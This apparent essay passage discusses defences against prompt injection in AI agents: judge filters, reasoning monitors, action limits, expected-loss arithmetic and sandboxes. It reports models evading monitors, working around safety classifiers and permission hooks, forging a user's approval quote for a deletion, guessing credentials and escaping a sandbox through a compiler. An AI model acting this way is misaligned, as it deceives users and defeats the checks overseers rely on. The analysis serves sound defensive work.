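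That exception matters because the cheapest way to get a strong filter is to use another copy of the model it protects. Different judge models already make many of the same mistakes, and copies of one model probably share even more. A copy may also favour its own model's output. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. That finding concerned grading, not blocking, but it gives developers a reason to hide the agent's identity from the judge as well as its arguments.

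Filters that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models grow more capable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes while reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

Limits on actions are the clearest exception to the theorem. A list of approved recipients blocks an email to a stranger whether or not anybody could decode the prompt that caused it. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that intelligence can't be separated from judgment holds only for defences that have to judge a text. A recipient list requires hardly any judgment when it runs, because its author decided beforehand who could receive email.

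### When the stakes rise faster than the robustness

The main argument for stricter limits concerns damage:

expected loss per attack = chance that the attack succeeds × damage if it does

In this invented example, a company's assistant handles small orders and obeys 1% of planted instructions. Each successful attack costs the company $1,000. The company then switches to a model that obeys only 0.1% and trusts it with contracts, where each successful attack costs $100,000. The last column adds a rule that a person must approve any payment above $5,000, and assumes that this person always catches the fraud.

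| | Old assistant | New assistant | New assistant with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Damage per success | $1,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per attack | $10 | $100 | $5 |
| Expected loss from 100 attacks | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attacks | 63% | 10% | 10% |

The new assistant fails far less often but costs the company ten times as much in expected losses. To bring these back to the old level without a cap, its failure rate would have to fall to 0.01%. In general,

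tolerable failure rate = tolerable loss per attack ÷ damage per success

so a hundredfold rise in damage requires a hundredfold fall in the failure rate.

The new assistant may also do more valuable work. If its benefits rise a hundredfold while expected losses rise only tenfold, the company is better off even without the cap, and a large business could reasonably accept an occasional loss of $100,000. This argument fails if a single loss would ruin the company or if somebody else bears it, such as the patients whose records an agent leaks. It is also weaker because many companies use the same few models. An attack that works on one customer's agent may work on thousands, so the losses may all come in the same week.

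It is hard to say how quickly the stakes are rising. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If potential damage also doubled every four months, it would rise a hundredfold in a little over two years. But damage doesn't have to grow with skill, since even a very capable agent can do little harm if it can only read a calendar. The stakes rise mainly because people give capable agents more access, and an owner can control an agent's access more easily than its failure rate.

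### Limits that the agent respects

A sandbox applies the same limits whatever text an attacker plants, but a capable agent can look for a way out of it. Hard limits therefore become less secure as models get better at hacking, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its skill. Agents also get around limits when nobody has attacked them. In under 0.01% of completions, Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission hooks (programs that check a command before it runs) to finish the user's task.

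In one of these cases, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. A required confirmation is a hard limit only if the software gets the answer directly from the person. If the agent can report the answer, the limit depends on the agent's honesty.

Such behaviour is much more common when a limit makes the task impossible. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every production model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious workarounds in about 20% of them. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this by presenting a login screen without the credentials. About half of Anthropic's training environments for computer use rewarded such tricks or left room for them. The company has withdrawn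 these environments from future training until it can improve them, and has added others that discourage the behaviour.

A limit works much better on an agent that rarely looks for a way around it. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that an agent finds in 1% of the runs in which it looks for one. An agent that looks in one run out of 10,000 will escape about once in a million runs, while an agent that looks every time, as the Claude models did at the login screens, will escape about once in a hundred. The sandbox is the same, so the ten-thousandfold difference comes entirely from the agent's disposition.

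Clear instructions can help keep a capable model within the boundaries of its task. During outside testing, Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler (a program that prepares code to run) outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. It also observed that models will use every tool they have in surprising ways unless told where a task's boundaries lie. The tester also fixed the flaw, and this fix protects against a hijacked agent that no longer follows its instructions.

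Greater capability can also make it easier for a model to do its job within strict limits, as it did for the two strongest models in the tests of CaMeL on teams of agents. Developers then have less reason to loosen those limits.
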